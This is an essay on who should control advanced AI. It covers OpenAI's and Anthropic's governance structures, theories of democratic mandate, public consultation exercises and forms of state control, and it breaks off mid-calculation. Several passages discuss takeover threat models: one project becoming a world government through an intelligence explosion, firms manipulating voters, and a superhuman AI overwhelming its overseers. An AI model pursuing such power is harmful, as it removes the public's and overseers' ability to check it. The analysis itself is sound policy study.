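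More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and their threat reversed the decision to remove Altman. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker writes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety.

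That finding makes the episode weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Employees might behave differently if they knew that lives were at stake. The episode is better evidence that the right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little control when staff can leave and take their knowledge with them. Anthropic has partly formalised its employees' power by giving them votes that could help to overrule the trust.

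OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have left its charity with money to give away but little control over the business. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In the restructuring it completed in October 2025, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

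The two states attached conditions before agreeing not to object. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Public benefit law alone would require them only to balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power.

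Many of the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this arrangement. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms protect the mission better than the earlier proposals did, but she doubts that such directors can ignore the money: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. The foundation itself, unlike Anthropic's trust, has an incentive to help the company succeed, because the value of its 26% stake determines how much it can give away.

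OpenAI's arrangement gives a role to officials whom voters can remove. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities on the public's behalf, and they can go to court if the foundation abandons its purpose or OpenAI breaks the arrangement's terms. By contrast, the lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman wrote in 2023 that the company itself and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the terms of Anthropic's trust.

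Oversight by the attorneys general of California and Delaware still gives the public only weak control over OpenAI. Voters in those states elect them mostly for other reasons, and people elsewhere cannot vote for them. The two officials can insist that OpenAI keep to its mission, but they did not write the mission and have no general power to decide what the company builds.

Private citizens have almost no way to hold OpenAI to its public purpose in court. Musk could try because he had co-founded the charity and given it tens of millions of dollars. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his money for that purpose and then turned itself into a business. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, and OpenAI completed it seven months later. By November 2026 the lawsuit had not undone the restructuring, and Stokel-Walker described OpenAI's foundation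 as still in control.

### Alphabet as the ordinary case

Alphabet has no trust, no controlling charity and no public benefit purpose in its charter. Shareholders elect the whole board every year, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. This is less entrenched than Anthropic's arrangement in one respect, because their shares lose the extra votes when sold, so their control shrinks with their ownership.

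DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried for years to get a separate legal structure, partly because its leaders thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. As a subsidiary, DeepMind needed Google's approval, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

Alphabet's shareholders can sue its directors over their ordinary duties, and such suits sometimes also benefit the public. In 2025 the company settled a case in which pension funds accused its leaders of exposing it to antitrust penalties, and agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. The funds sued to protect the value of their stock, and could not have sued on the ground that Google's conduct harmed everyone else.

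### Whether structure changes what companies do

If structure matters much, companies with such different structures should behave differently. Lévesque tested this in her study for the AI Now Institute, a research group generally critical of the industry. The study was published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. She describes each company's legal form, assesses what the company has done in practice, and then looks for ways to enforce its mission. OpenAI is especially useful because it has changed form, so she can compare it with its earlier self as well as with its rivals.

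She concludes that the companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest." Because she says "any," a single clear exception would refute the claim, and there are several candidates.

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared speeding up an AI race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took a commercially valuable lead with the public. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2026 Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, putting at risk a contract worth up to $200 million, in addition to whatever it lost when it was declared a supply chain risk.

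In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it worried about misuse, though it had no product to sell at the time. In 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, which it had adopted after employees protested against an earlier military project. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications.

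Each of these decisions could also have a commercial explanation. Cutting off Chinese customers pleases the US government, refusing the Pentagon may attract engineers, and Google might have lost the bid anyway. But if every sacrifice counts as marketing, no behaviour could show that a company had put its mission first, and the finding no longer depends on what companies do. The 2022 decision is the hardest to explain commercially, because Anthropic was small, needed money and gave up the chance to be first.

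Lévesque's conclusion is too strong as worded, but the same cases support her broader suspicion that legal form matters little. The ordinary corporation walked away from the largest contract, under pressure from its staff. Anthropic held Claude back before it had set up its trust, so the founders' own judgment must explain that choice.

The sums also tend to be small compared with what these companies now earn. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing that Lévesque cites, and $200 million is about 0.6% of that. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly." None of these examples shows a company giving up something it needed in order to pay for its next model.

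### Why a good company may not reduce the harm

Even a company that passed Kreps's test might achieve little. In *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* (2023), the economist Joshua Gans models the problem and concludes that socially minded governance cannot control AGI. He assumes favourable conditions, in which the dangers of AGI are real, safe AGI products are possible, and some funders will accept lower profits for safety. These funders set up a developer that aims to minimise harm. It competes with ordinary firms that would sell unrestricted AGI, the source of the harm.

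The argument starts with the market and works back to the laboratory. Once both safe and unrestricted products exist, the socially minded developer can reduce harm only by getting customers to use its safe version instead. It can cut its price to attract them, but a rival can do the same.

To see how expensive this becomes, suppose a customer values the unrestricted product at $100 a year and the safe one at $70, and each costs $20 to supply.

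- The for-profit firm can lower its price to $20 without making a loss, which leaves the customer $100 − $20 = $80 better off.
- To match that, the safe product would have to sell for $70 − $80 = −$10. The developer would be paying people to use it.
- Its loss on each customer is then $20 + $10 = $30, or $3 billion a year for 100 million customers.

The funders would have to keep paying as long as the rival stayed ready to sell. In Gans's model this costs too much, so they do not pay, and people keep using the unrestricted product.

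This result weakens the developer's reason to race. Getting to AGI first would do little to discourage other firms from investing, because they would expect the developer to back away from a ruinous price war. The developer can foresee this, so it does not spend what it would take to pre-empt them. It ends up sharing the market with the firms whose products it was meant to displace.

The result depends on the law letting firms sell unrestricted AGI. If a legislature banned it, or made sellers pay for the harm, the safe product would not need a subsidy. The argument also needs enough customers who prefer the unrestricted product and do not bear the harm themselves. A hospital or a bank that would have to answer for a disaster might pay extra for the safe product, which would make the careful choice profitable too. Finally, the funders have to run out of money before the rivals give up.

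Gans's most important assumption for the case for a handover is that developing AGI first does not give a company power over everyone else. In the model, rivals can still develop and sell their products. In Forethought's scenario of a single project pulling far ahead, the leader could block them, and the model would no longer apply. A well-meaning company could then prevent the harm only by using power that Chan thinks no company should have.

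Anthropic's conduct fits the model reasonably well. It will not slow down alone, though Mowshowitz notes that it accepts outside evaluators inside the company. A developer would act in much the same way whether it believed Gans or only wanted an excuse.

### Protecting a mission and answering to the public

Anthropic and OpenAI designed their structures mainly to stop investors from forcing them to put profit first. This is a sensible aim, but a structure can fully achieve it without making the company any more accountable to the public. Public accountability requires that people outside the company can demand reasons for a decision and act if the reasons are bad. Taking away investors' power over directors can even make the directors less accountable, because it removes one of the few outside checks on them, which someone else then has to replace.

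Bernanke answered to elected officials as chairman of the Federal Reserve in a way he does not as a member of Anthropic's trust. The Fed chairmanship, which he held from 2006 to 2014, was deliberately independent, and politicians could not dismiss him over interest rates. But a president had nominated him and the Senate had confirmed him. He had to explain himself to Congress twice a year, and Congress could have rewritten the law that gave him his powers. He is also independent on the trust, where Anthropic describes his role as helping to hold the company to its mission, but the other trustees appointed him and will decide whether he stays.

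## What a democratic mandate is and whether a company could have one

The public doesn't elect the board of a bakery or an airline, and hardly anyone thinks it should. Customers can buy elsewhere, and a legislature can overrule the company on anything that affects everyone else. The lack of a public vote on Onus's directors is therefore not an objection by itself. It becomes one if holding AGI lets the company make decisions that other people cannot escape, because that is roughly what a government does.

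### Legitimacy and a mandate

Suppose Onus's AGI runs a country's electricity network. During a cold winter, electricity runs short and Onus chooses which districts to cut off. It is able to do this, but so is a hacker who steals its passwords. It may be acting legally, under a contract with the network's owner that no resident ever saw. Most residents may like Onus, at least until they lose electricity themselves, and its schedule may save more lives than any the energy ministry could have devised.

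None of this settles whether Onus has legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for the residents. Treating good results as proof of that right is a tempting mistake, which the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat and still have no right to choose the patient's meals. Rost (2026) explains the fallacy in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which tests theories of authority on the case of an AI that governs.

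A democratic mandate is authority given by the people a decision binds, through a process that treats them as equals and lets them withdraw that authority later. A vote among Onus's shareholders would not provide one, because most of the people in the dark own no shares. A vote among customers weighted by spending would not provide one either, because it would not treat them as equals. A referendum that gave Onus the network permanently would also fail, because nobody could later withdraw the authority it gave.

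### Three accounts of where the right comes from

Some philosophers think that only the people bound by a decision can authorise it. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice, and that everyone's judgment is fallible and biased towards their own experience. He concludes that the fair response is to give each person a say that everyone can see is equal. A resident whose district goes dark can see that some people's judgment counted and his did not. Onus may have given his interests the same weight as everyone else's, but he has only its word for that. On this view, Onus could become legitimate only if a body that answers to the residents gave it the job, and appointing better directors would not change that.

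Joseph Raz's account is more favorable to Onus. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. One of his examples is an arbitrator, who weighs the reasons that apply to two people in a dispute and gives them a decision to follow in place of their own calculations. The residents already have reason to keep the hospitals running and to stop the whole network from collapsing, and they cannot coordinate this if each household decides for itself. On Raz's account, if following Onus's schedule achieves these aims better than relying on their own judgment, they should follow it, whether or not they elected Onus.

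But authority of this kind covers only some matters and some people. Skill at rationing electricity gives Onus no authority over taxes, and it may give none over an engineer who understands the network better than Onus does. Raz later made explicit that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Whether to build superintelligence is plausibly one of those matters. Rost adds that people must be able to check the authority's record for themselves. Residents can count blackouts, but they could not check a plan whose effects take thirty years to appear, or one that only another AGI could assess.

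Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane wrote "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006) about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which cannot be fully democratic because there is no world electorate. They judge an institution's legitimacy by whether democratic states continue to consent to it and whether it respects basic human rights, provides benefits that people would not get without it, and keeps to its declared goals and procedures. Outsiders must have enough information to judge this and be able to challenge the institution's goals as well as its performance.

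Buchanan and Keohane did not have companies in mind, but a company whose AGI affects every country raises the same difficulty. Onus could respect human rights and bring enormous benefits, but it has no consent from democratic states beyond permission to do business, and it decides what outsiders may see. It could improve on both counts by admitting inspectors, publishing its reasons and seeking an agreement with a group of democracies, all without an election. So their standard allows a company to become legitimate by degrees, whereas Christiano's requires someone else to give it authority.

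Their test of benefit also compares an institution with its alternatives. They think its legitimacy comes into question once a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better, provided the drawbacks of switching aren't excessive. This is close to Chan's idea of a transition, and may justify it better than his own argument does. Onus could have a decent claim to hold AGI while the only alternatives are worse, and lose it when a good successor exists, unless the handover would be dangerous, which would count as an excessive drawback.

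### When holding AGI would amount to governing

In Forethought's scenario, where the first AGI project becomes a world government, much depends on who has final authority over the AGI. Developers can write it a constitution, but someone has to interpret unclear passages and someone has to be able to amend the text. Forethought thinks the project's governing board is the obvious choice. In a private company, the chief executive might have final authority instead, and Forethought thinks autocracy would then be likely. Even if the company's ordinary governance kept working, its largest shareholders would hold power over everyone.

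The last word over an AGI becomes government of the world only if an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI, leaves nobody able to stop the project. Each of Forethought's three conditions removes a different obstacle:

- It has to be fast, or legislatures and rivals will have time to respond.
- It has to last, because if the gains ran out after a few months the project would have a superb research assistant but no way to defeat an army.
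- It has to happen mostly inside one project, since a project that needs new chips from outsiders at each step has to keep those outsiders willing.

There is some evidence for the first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. But he reports that this is starting to happen across the industry, which counts against one project leaving all the others behind. Nobody yet knows how long the acceleration will last.

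Forethought expects a state to step in before a private company gets that far. Its argument therefore shows more clearly that whoever ends up with AGI would need a mandate than that a company will be the one to get it. A company could still avoid state intervention if its government noticed too late, or had come to depend on it as the US military came to depend on Claude.

A company can also acquire some of a government's power without ruling anyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which Amodei ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. They control large data centres, know best how to use the models, and have daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate. A company that can change what voters believe can influence the legislature that regulates it. Newspapers and social networks have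 long had some of this power, and most democracies have asked them to behave well without requiring a mandate. It seems sensible to treat the need for a mandate as a matter of degree, with the need growing as people become less able to avoid or overrule the company.

### Five things people call democratic

Company leaders often promise that AI will be democratic, and the word can mean at least five things.

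| Sense of "democratic" | What the public gets | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | Use of the system | What the system will do, and for whom |
| Shared benefits | Money, medicines, cheaper goods | How much to share, unless a law sets the amount |
| Consultation | A hearing | Which questions to ask and which answers to follow |
| Authorisation | The right to grant or refuse power | Whatever the public leaves to it |
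| Accountability | Explanations, and a way to punish or remove the holder | Everyday choices, at its own risk |

A democratic mandate needs authorisation, which means that people grant the power, and accountability, which means that they can withdraw it. Access, benefits and consultation are not enough, because a king could give his subjects all three and they still could not choose or remove him.

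OpenAI's statements are most specific about access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. OpenAI aims to reach the second by putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". But a billion people can use a model while one company keeps the weights, writes the rules and decides when to switch it off. Altman's passages on prosperity are about benefits. He suggests, for example, that governments may need new economic models so that everyone shares in the gains.

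Altman also asks for authorisation. He wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". The word "just" implies that the labs would keep some say, but he does not specify how much. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into transparency, a duty to justify decisions to some forum, and the possibility of sanctions. Altman invites scrutiny and promises to be open about when and why OpenAI changes its principles, which offers a good deal of transparency, a little justification and no possibility of sanctions.

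In *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, The Decoder complains that Altman leaves out the obvious alternative of many competing providers, and that this omission lets OpenAI stay central while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. It also asks how a democratic process would work while AI companies put millions into political campaigns. OpenAI has since answered the complaint about competition, at least in words. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

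Their main proposal that day was for AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they think society must decide how large the gap should be. They do not say how society would decide, where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

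The title of their statement is also ambiguous. If only seven people controlled superintelligence, people would still be in control, so human control is compatible with oligarchy. OpenAI rejects that outcome in *Introducing AI Futures*, which includes the principle that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy or "the basic architecture of human society".

Amodei's remarks of 25 November came out of a dispute about whether AI should govern, and they mostly did not address which people should govern AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported Amodei's reply that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that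 society should not give up its legitimacy or its right to govern itself for efficiency or security. He called handing governance to AI a terrible idea, the same phrase Altman had used that month about handing society's future to AI.

Constantin explains in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) that Amodei treats automating particular tasks as a separate matter. Amodei has mixed views on AI that drives cars, designs drugs or writes software from start to finish. He would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI with too little supervision, and perhaps a slower rollout where jobs are at risk. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products.

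His earlier remarks fit Raz's account well. In February he said he expected people to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, and he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Sorting these cases is hard because whoever does it is already governing. In a 2024 essay Amodei described, only as a possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward. Distributing resources this way looks much more like governing than like driving a car.

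The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks all this comes too late. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all, and he doubts that any public would vote for a machine designed to replace its labour. He also points to two interviews. In September CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. Amodei said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then said he didn't know about handing it over and spoke of oversight or joint governance, which would take years. In February he had suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. That argument is about efficiency, and it is hard to reconcile with the principle he announced in November.

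Lovely goes further and concludes that Amodei would never agree to be fully subordinate to any government. This is harder to reconcile with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law to require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic would be subordinate on those points if Congress passed the law. But Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, so he does not offer the public the choice Lovely wants it to have. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, which leaves that judgment with Anthropic.

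In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to evaluators whom a company invites in. He argues that bank supervisors work because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Invited evaluators, he writes, will either depend on the company's investors for their pay or earn a fifth of what the people beside them earn and soon apply for a job there. Karpf is too quick to conclude that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since the September essay also asks governments to impose evaluators on other companies. But Karpf's worry about pay is a good one, and a legal mandate would not resolve it unless the law also settled who pays the evaluators.

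### Whether consultation can supply a mandate

Anthropic ran the best-known attempt to let the public write an AI system's values. In 2023, with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, it recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own, and cast about 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Researchers kept the statements that had support across opinion groups and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

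The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them as equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. This is decent evidence that public input need not make a model worse.

The exercise had little effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company replaced the old list of principles with the much longer document that Abiri calls a placeholder.

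OpenAI began its own programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, in May 2023. It gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways for the public to deliberate about AI's behaviour. OpenAI said openly that the results would not bind it for the time being. In January 2024 it announced a team to continue the work, and in August 2025 it published a comparison of its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people in various countries. The participants mostly agreed with the rules, and where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone.

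Lovely cites the criticism that such exercises are little more than "market research", because the company decides whether and how to use what it hears. This understates the value of the sampling. Choosing people to resemble the population gives each citizen a roughly equal chance of being heard, which is more than most lobbying does. But 1,000 Americans cannot authorise anything for users in dozens of other countries, and neither company gave its participants any power to insist on an answer or withdraw it later. The companies also asked participants how a model should behave but didn't ask who should control it.

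Ireland shows how consultation can lead to a mandate. In 2017, a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen members and a chair recommended that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. The authority to make the change came from a referendum of the whole electorate in May 2018, not from the assembly's recommendation. Onus could convene an excellent assembly, but someone with the right to decide would still have to act on its recommendations.

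### What the polls measure

Opinion polls use the same sort of sample and take less effort from everyone involved. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

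That last clause makes the Quinnipiac result more informative, because it reminded people of a downside. It did not mention others, such as losing a lead to China, and some of the 86% would presumably have answered differently if it had. The 63% is harder to interpret because the question combined two different pauses. Castro reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year in which 57% opposed a data centre in their own community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Some people may therefore want the pause to keep their electricity bills down.

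These answers are good evidence that Americans want more public control than they have, but they do not show whom Americans would trust with AGI. A person can want strict rules for a company without wanting anyone to take its place. A poll also cannot authorise anybody. Even if 86% had told Quinnipiac that they were happy for Onus to run everything, Onus would still have lacked a mandate.

### Whether consent can be indirect

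The philosopher Émile Torres argues that AI companies talk about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent (Torres, *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, 2026). One reply is that people consent when they become customers, since more than a billion people use these systems and most do so voluntarily.

Customers and recruits do have influence. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This may well improve companies' behaviour, but the people with the most influence are the engineers every company wants to hire and the businesses that spend the most. A customer also agrees only to her own use of a product, not on behalf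 of a neighbour who loses his job to it, and she may not feel free to refuse AGI if her competitors all use it.

A better argument is that voters have consented to the race through the officials they elected. Congress could forbid or restrict the development of AGI and has not done so. In late September 2026, company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary and "morally binding" agreement under which they regulate themselves. Austin reports that President Trump had earlier threatened these leaders with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down.

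Austin regards these arrangements as undemocratic because officials and executives made them in private and because the polls point the other way. The polls are a weak reason, since representatives often defy them and keep their mandate until the next election. The private decision-making is a better one. Allowing a company to carry on does not grant it authority, just as a city that allows a taxi firm to operate does not put it in charge of transport. The accord also gives the public no way to enforce anything. The companies are modelling a new standards body on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, but that organisation answers to a federal agency, and Austin notes that the new one would not.

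Legislative silence is also poor evidence of consent because a legislature can hardly have approved a decision it has not yet understood. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) observes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI may go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. His call to slow development partly addresses this problem, since he thinks slowing down would also give society more time to deliberate.

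A legislature could nevertheless give a company a real mandate. Democracies already delegate large powers to unelected bodies such as central banks, and they could in principle delegate to Onus. An act might let Onus run an AGI for stated purposes, require it to explain itself to a committee, and allow the legislature to end the arrangement by an ordinary vote. Onus would then have the kind of mandate a central bank has, though only from that country's citizens and only for the purposes in the act.

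Rost points out that such delegation works because the legislature can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. He fears that an AI far more capable than its overseers would reverse this relationship, because it would understand them much better than they understood it. A company that controlled such a system could have the same advantage. If the inspectors needed the AGI's help to understand its plans, the legislature could still legally revoke the mandate but would have to rely on Onus to learn when it should.

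## Government control as a stage

If the problem with Onus controlling AGI is that nobody elected it, an elected government seems the natural body to take over next. Government control could range from a rule about testing to ownership of the whole company, and American law makes some of these steps far easier than others.

### Five forms of state control

| Form | What passes to the government | What the company keeps |
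|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Limits on what the company may train, release or sell | Shares, directors, weights and every decision the rules leave open |
| Public shareholding | Part of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | The weights and everyday decisions |
| Public-private partnership | Whatever the contract lists, such as early access to models | Ownership, and the right not to renew |
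| Emergency direction | First call on the company's products for a time | Ownership, directors and normally the weights |
| Nationalisation | Everything | A claim to compensation |

Congress could license AGI or forbid it, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which plainly includes selling AI. A president acting alone needs an existing statute that authorizes the action. Export law has proved the most useful so far, because it lets the Commerce Department keep listed technology from foreigners, including those inside the United States. But Congress wrote it to deny technology to other countries, not to judge whether a model is safe for Americans. In 2024 the Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so stretching an old law to cover AGI is riskier than it used to be.

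To become a shareholder, the government needs either money from Congress or the company's consent. The Trump administration already has stakes in Intel and US Steel. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacks these as nationalisation by politicians who call their opponents socialists. In 2025 Intel gave the government about 10% of its stock, largely in return for grants Congress had already approved, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At US Steel the government holds a single "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in Onus with a veto over releases would cost the public almost nothing and give it much more control than 10% of the profits would.

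It is less clear whether the government may demand shares in return for help. In 2008 it took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG as a condition of rescuing the company. A claims court judge ruled in 2015 that the law did not permit this. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017 because the shareholder who sued had no right to bring the claim, which left the question open.

Defence companies are the usual model for a partnership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists how the US government controls defence companies it does not own: it is their main customer, decides who gets security clearances, places its own staff in their plants, and can restrict foreign investors. Being the main customer matters most, but it applies least well to AI companies. Lockheed Martin makes most of its money from the US government, whereas Anthropic's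 disputed Pentagon contract was worth well under 1% of its recent revenue, so Anthropic could afford to refuse.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, an emergency law that Congress has to renew from time to time, lets the president make companies accept government orders for national defence and fill them before any others. It does not clearly let him order a product the company has never made, such as a version of Claude without its restrictions, and no court has settled the point. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows him to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Congress had factories in mind when it wrote that law, so a judge would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a plant.

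Outright nationalisation needs authorisation from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and rejected the idea. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, and he gave the mills back. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in the opinion later courts have relied on most, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his actions and weakest when he defies Congress.

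The Court took eight weeks to rule, and its order worked because a steel mill stays in one place. Officials who seized Onus could copy the weights in an afternoon and keep using the copy after a judge ordered them to return the original. A statute passed beforehand would therefore protect the company and the public better than a lawsuit afterwards. The statute would also have to provide for compensation, as with any other taking.

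### Why the state might be the better holder

One argument for moving control to the state, made by Forethought, is that democracies have more practice than company boards at handling political power. The move would also change which law protects people. The First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches, bind the government but generally not companies. Onus's terms of service may well allow it to search users' conversations for signs of disloyalty. If a federal agency did the same, the people it searched could bring a constitutional challenge. Voters could also dismiss the politicians in charge without having to own shares.

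A state also has authority over Onus's competitors. Neither a better board nor a public-spirited buyer could acquire that authority. A state can halt every laboratory within its borders at once, so it could slow down without giving up its place to the next company. It can halt laboratories abroad only by agreement or threat.

The government would probably step in anyway, as Forethought expects, so it may as well do so on terms settled beforehand. Bostrom, who opposes nationalisation, gives one of the better explanations of why it would. An AGI company would be enormously rich and central to national security, but it would have few employees for its size. It could not spread factories across important political districts, as defence companies do partly to protect themselves, and voters might blame it for the jobs they had lost.

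Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues more bluntly that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs cannot be left in control of it. The comparison is fair for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but it is harder to apply when the same model is doing a bakery's accounts. Warheads have no civilian use, so a state can own all of them without running the economy, whereas a state that owned all AGI might end up running much of the economy.

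In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He expected something closer to a joint venture with the laboratories than a formal nationalisation, with the main researchers working at a secure site. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

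As of early December 2026, the United States has no such project, at least in public. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that began in November 2025 and gives scientists AI tools and computing power. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he could still be right. He correctly predicted that national security officials would get involved, but so far they have worked through export rules, purchasing law and voluntary agreements, and the companies have kept the weights and the researchers.

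### Why the state might be worse

An American government has a mandate only from Americans, who Bostrom says make up 4.2% of the world's population. Nationalisation would therefore leave the other 95.8% without a say or a share. A person in Lagos who objects that she never voted for Onus's directors could make the same objection to control by the US Congress, which she didn't elect either.

Even Americans might lose their say if the project were secret. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and they learned very little. Harry Truman found out about it only after he became president. Elected officials oversaw the project and Congress funded it, but hardly anyone who could have objected knew about it. An AGI project would have similar reasons for secrecy, since a spy who copied the weights would have the whole system.

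Fast AI progress would leave even fewer people making the decisions. Bostrom compares it to a military campaign, which depends on the judgment of commanders in the field and can't be managed by issuing regulations. If he is right, a few officials would in practice make the decisions in a government project, and Congress would hear about them later. The same would be true of a few executives at a company, but the officials would also command the police and the army.

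A government with AGI might be impossible to remove. A president who loses an election has to leave partly because soldiers, tax collectors and police officers would stop obeying him. AGI could do much of the work he needs them for, and Bostrom mentions intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military tasks. The state can seize a company that becomes too powerful, but no one inside the country could do the same to the state. Forethought thinks other countries might still have some influence over it, by threatening war or withholding the parts needed to make advanced chips, but it would be reckless to depend on either.

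In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objects that every revolution in communications technology has brought calls for the state to manage or own it, always for much the same reasons. This history is a reason to be suspicious of the latest call, but not a strong one. Many democracies ran their own telephone networks for decades, and although they were often slow to install lines, this did not lead to tyranny. However, a telephone network could not replace an army, as AGI might, so the precedent does little to ease the fear that a government controlling AGI could become impossible to remove.

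### Comparing a national project with a stock market

Bostrom prefers to leave AGI with companies whose shares people anywhere can buy, arguing that this would be fairer than an American state project. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything.

For the state project, he assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. The coefficient is based on a curve showing the cumulative share of the total stake, with the world's people ordered from smallest stake to largest. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises in a straight line to 1.

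- The area under the line is a triangle: ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021.
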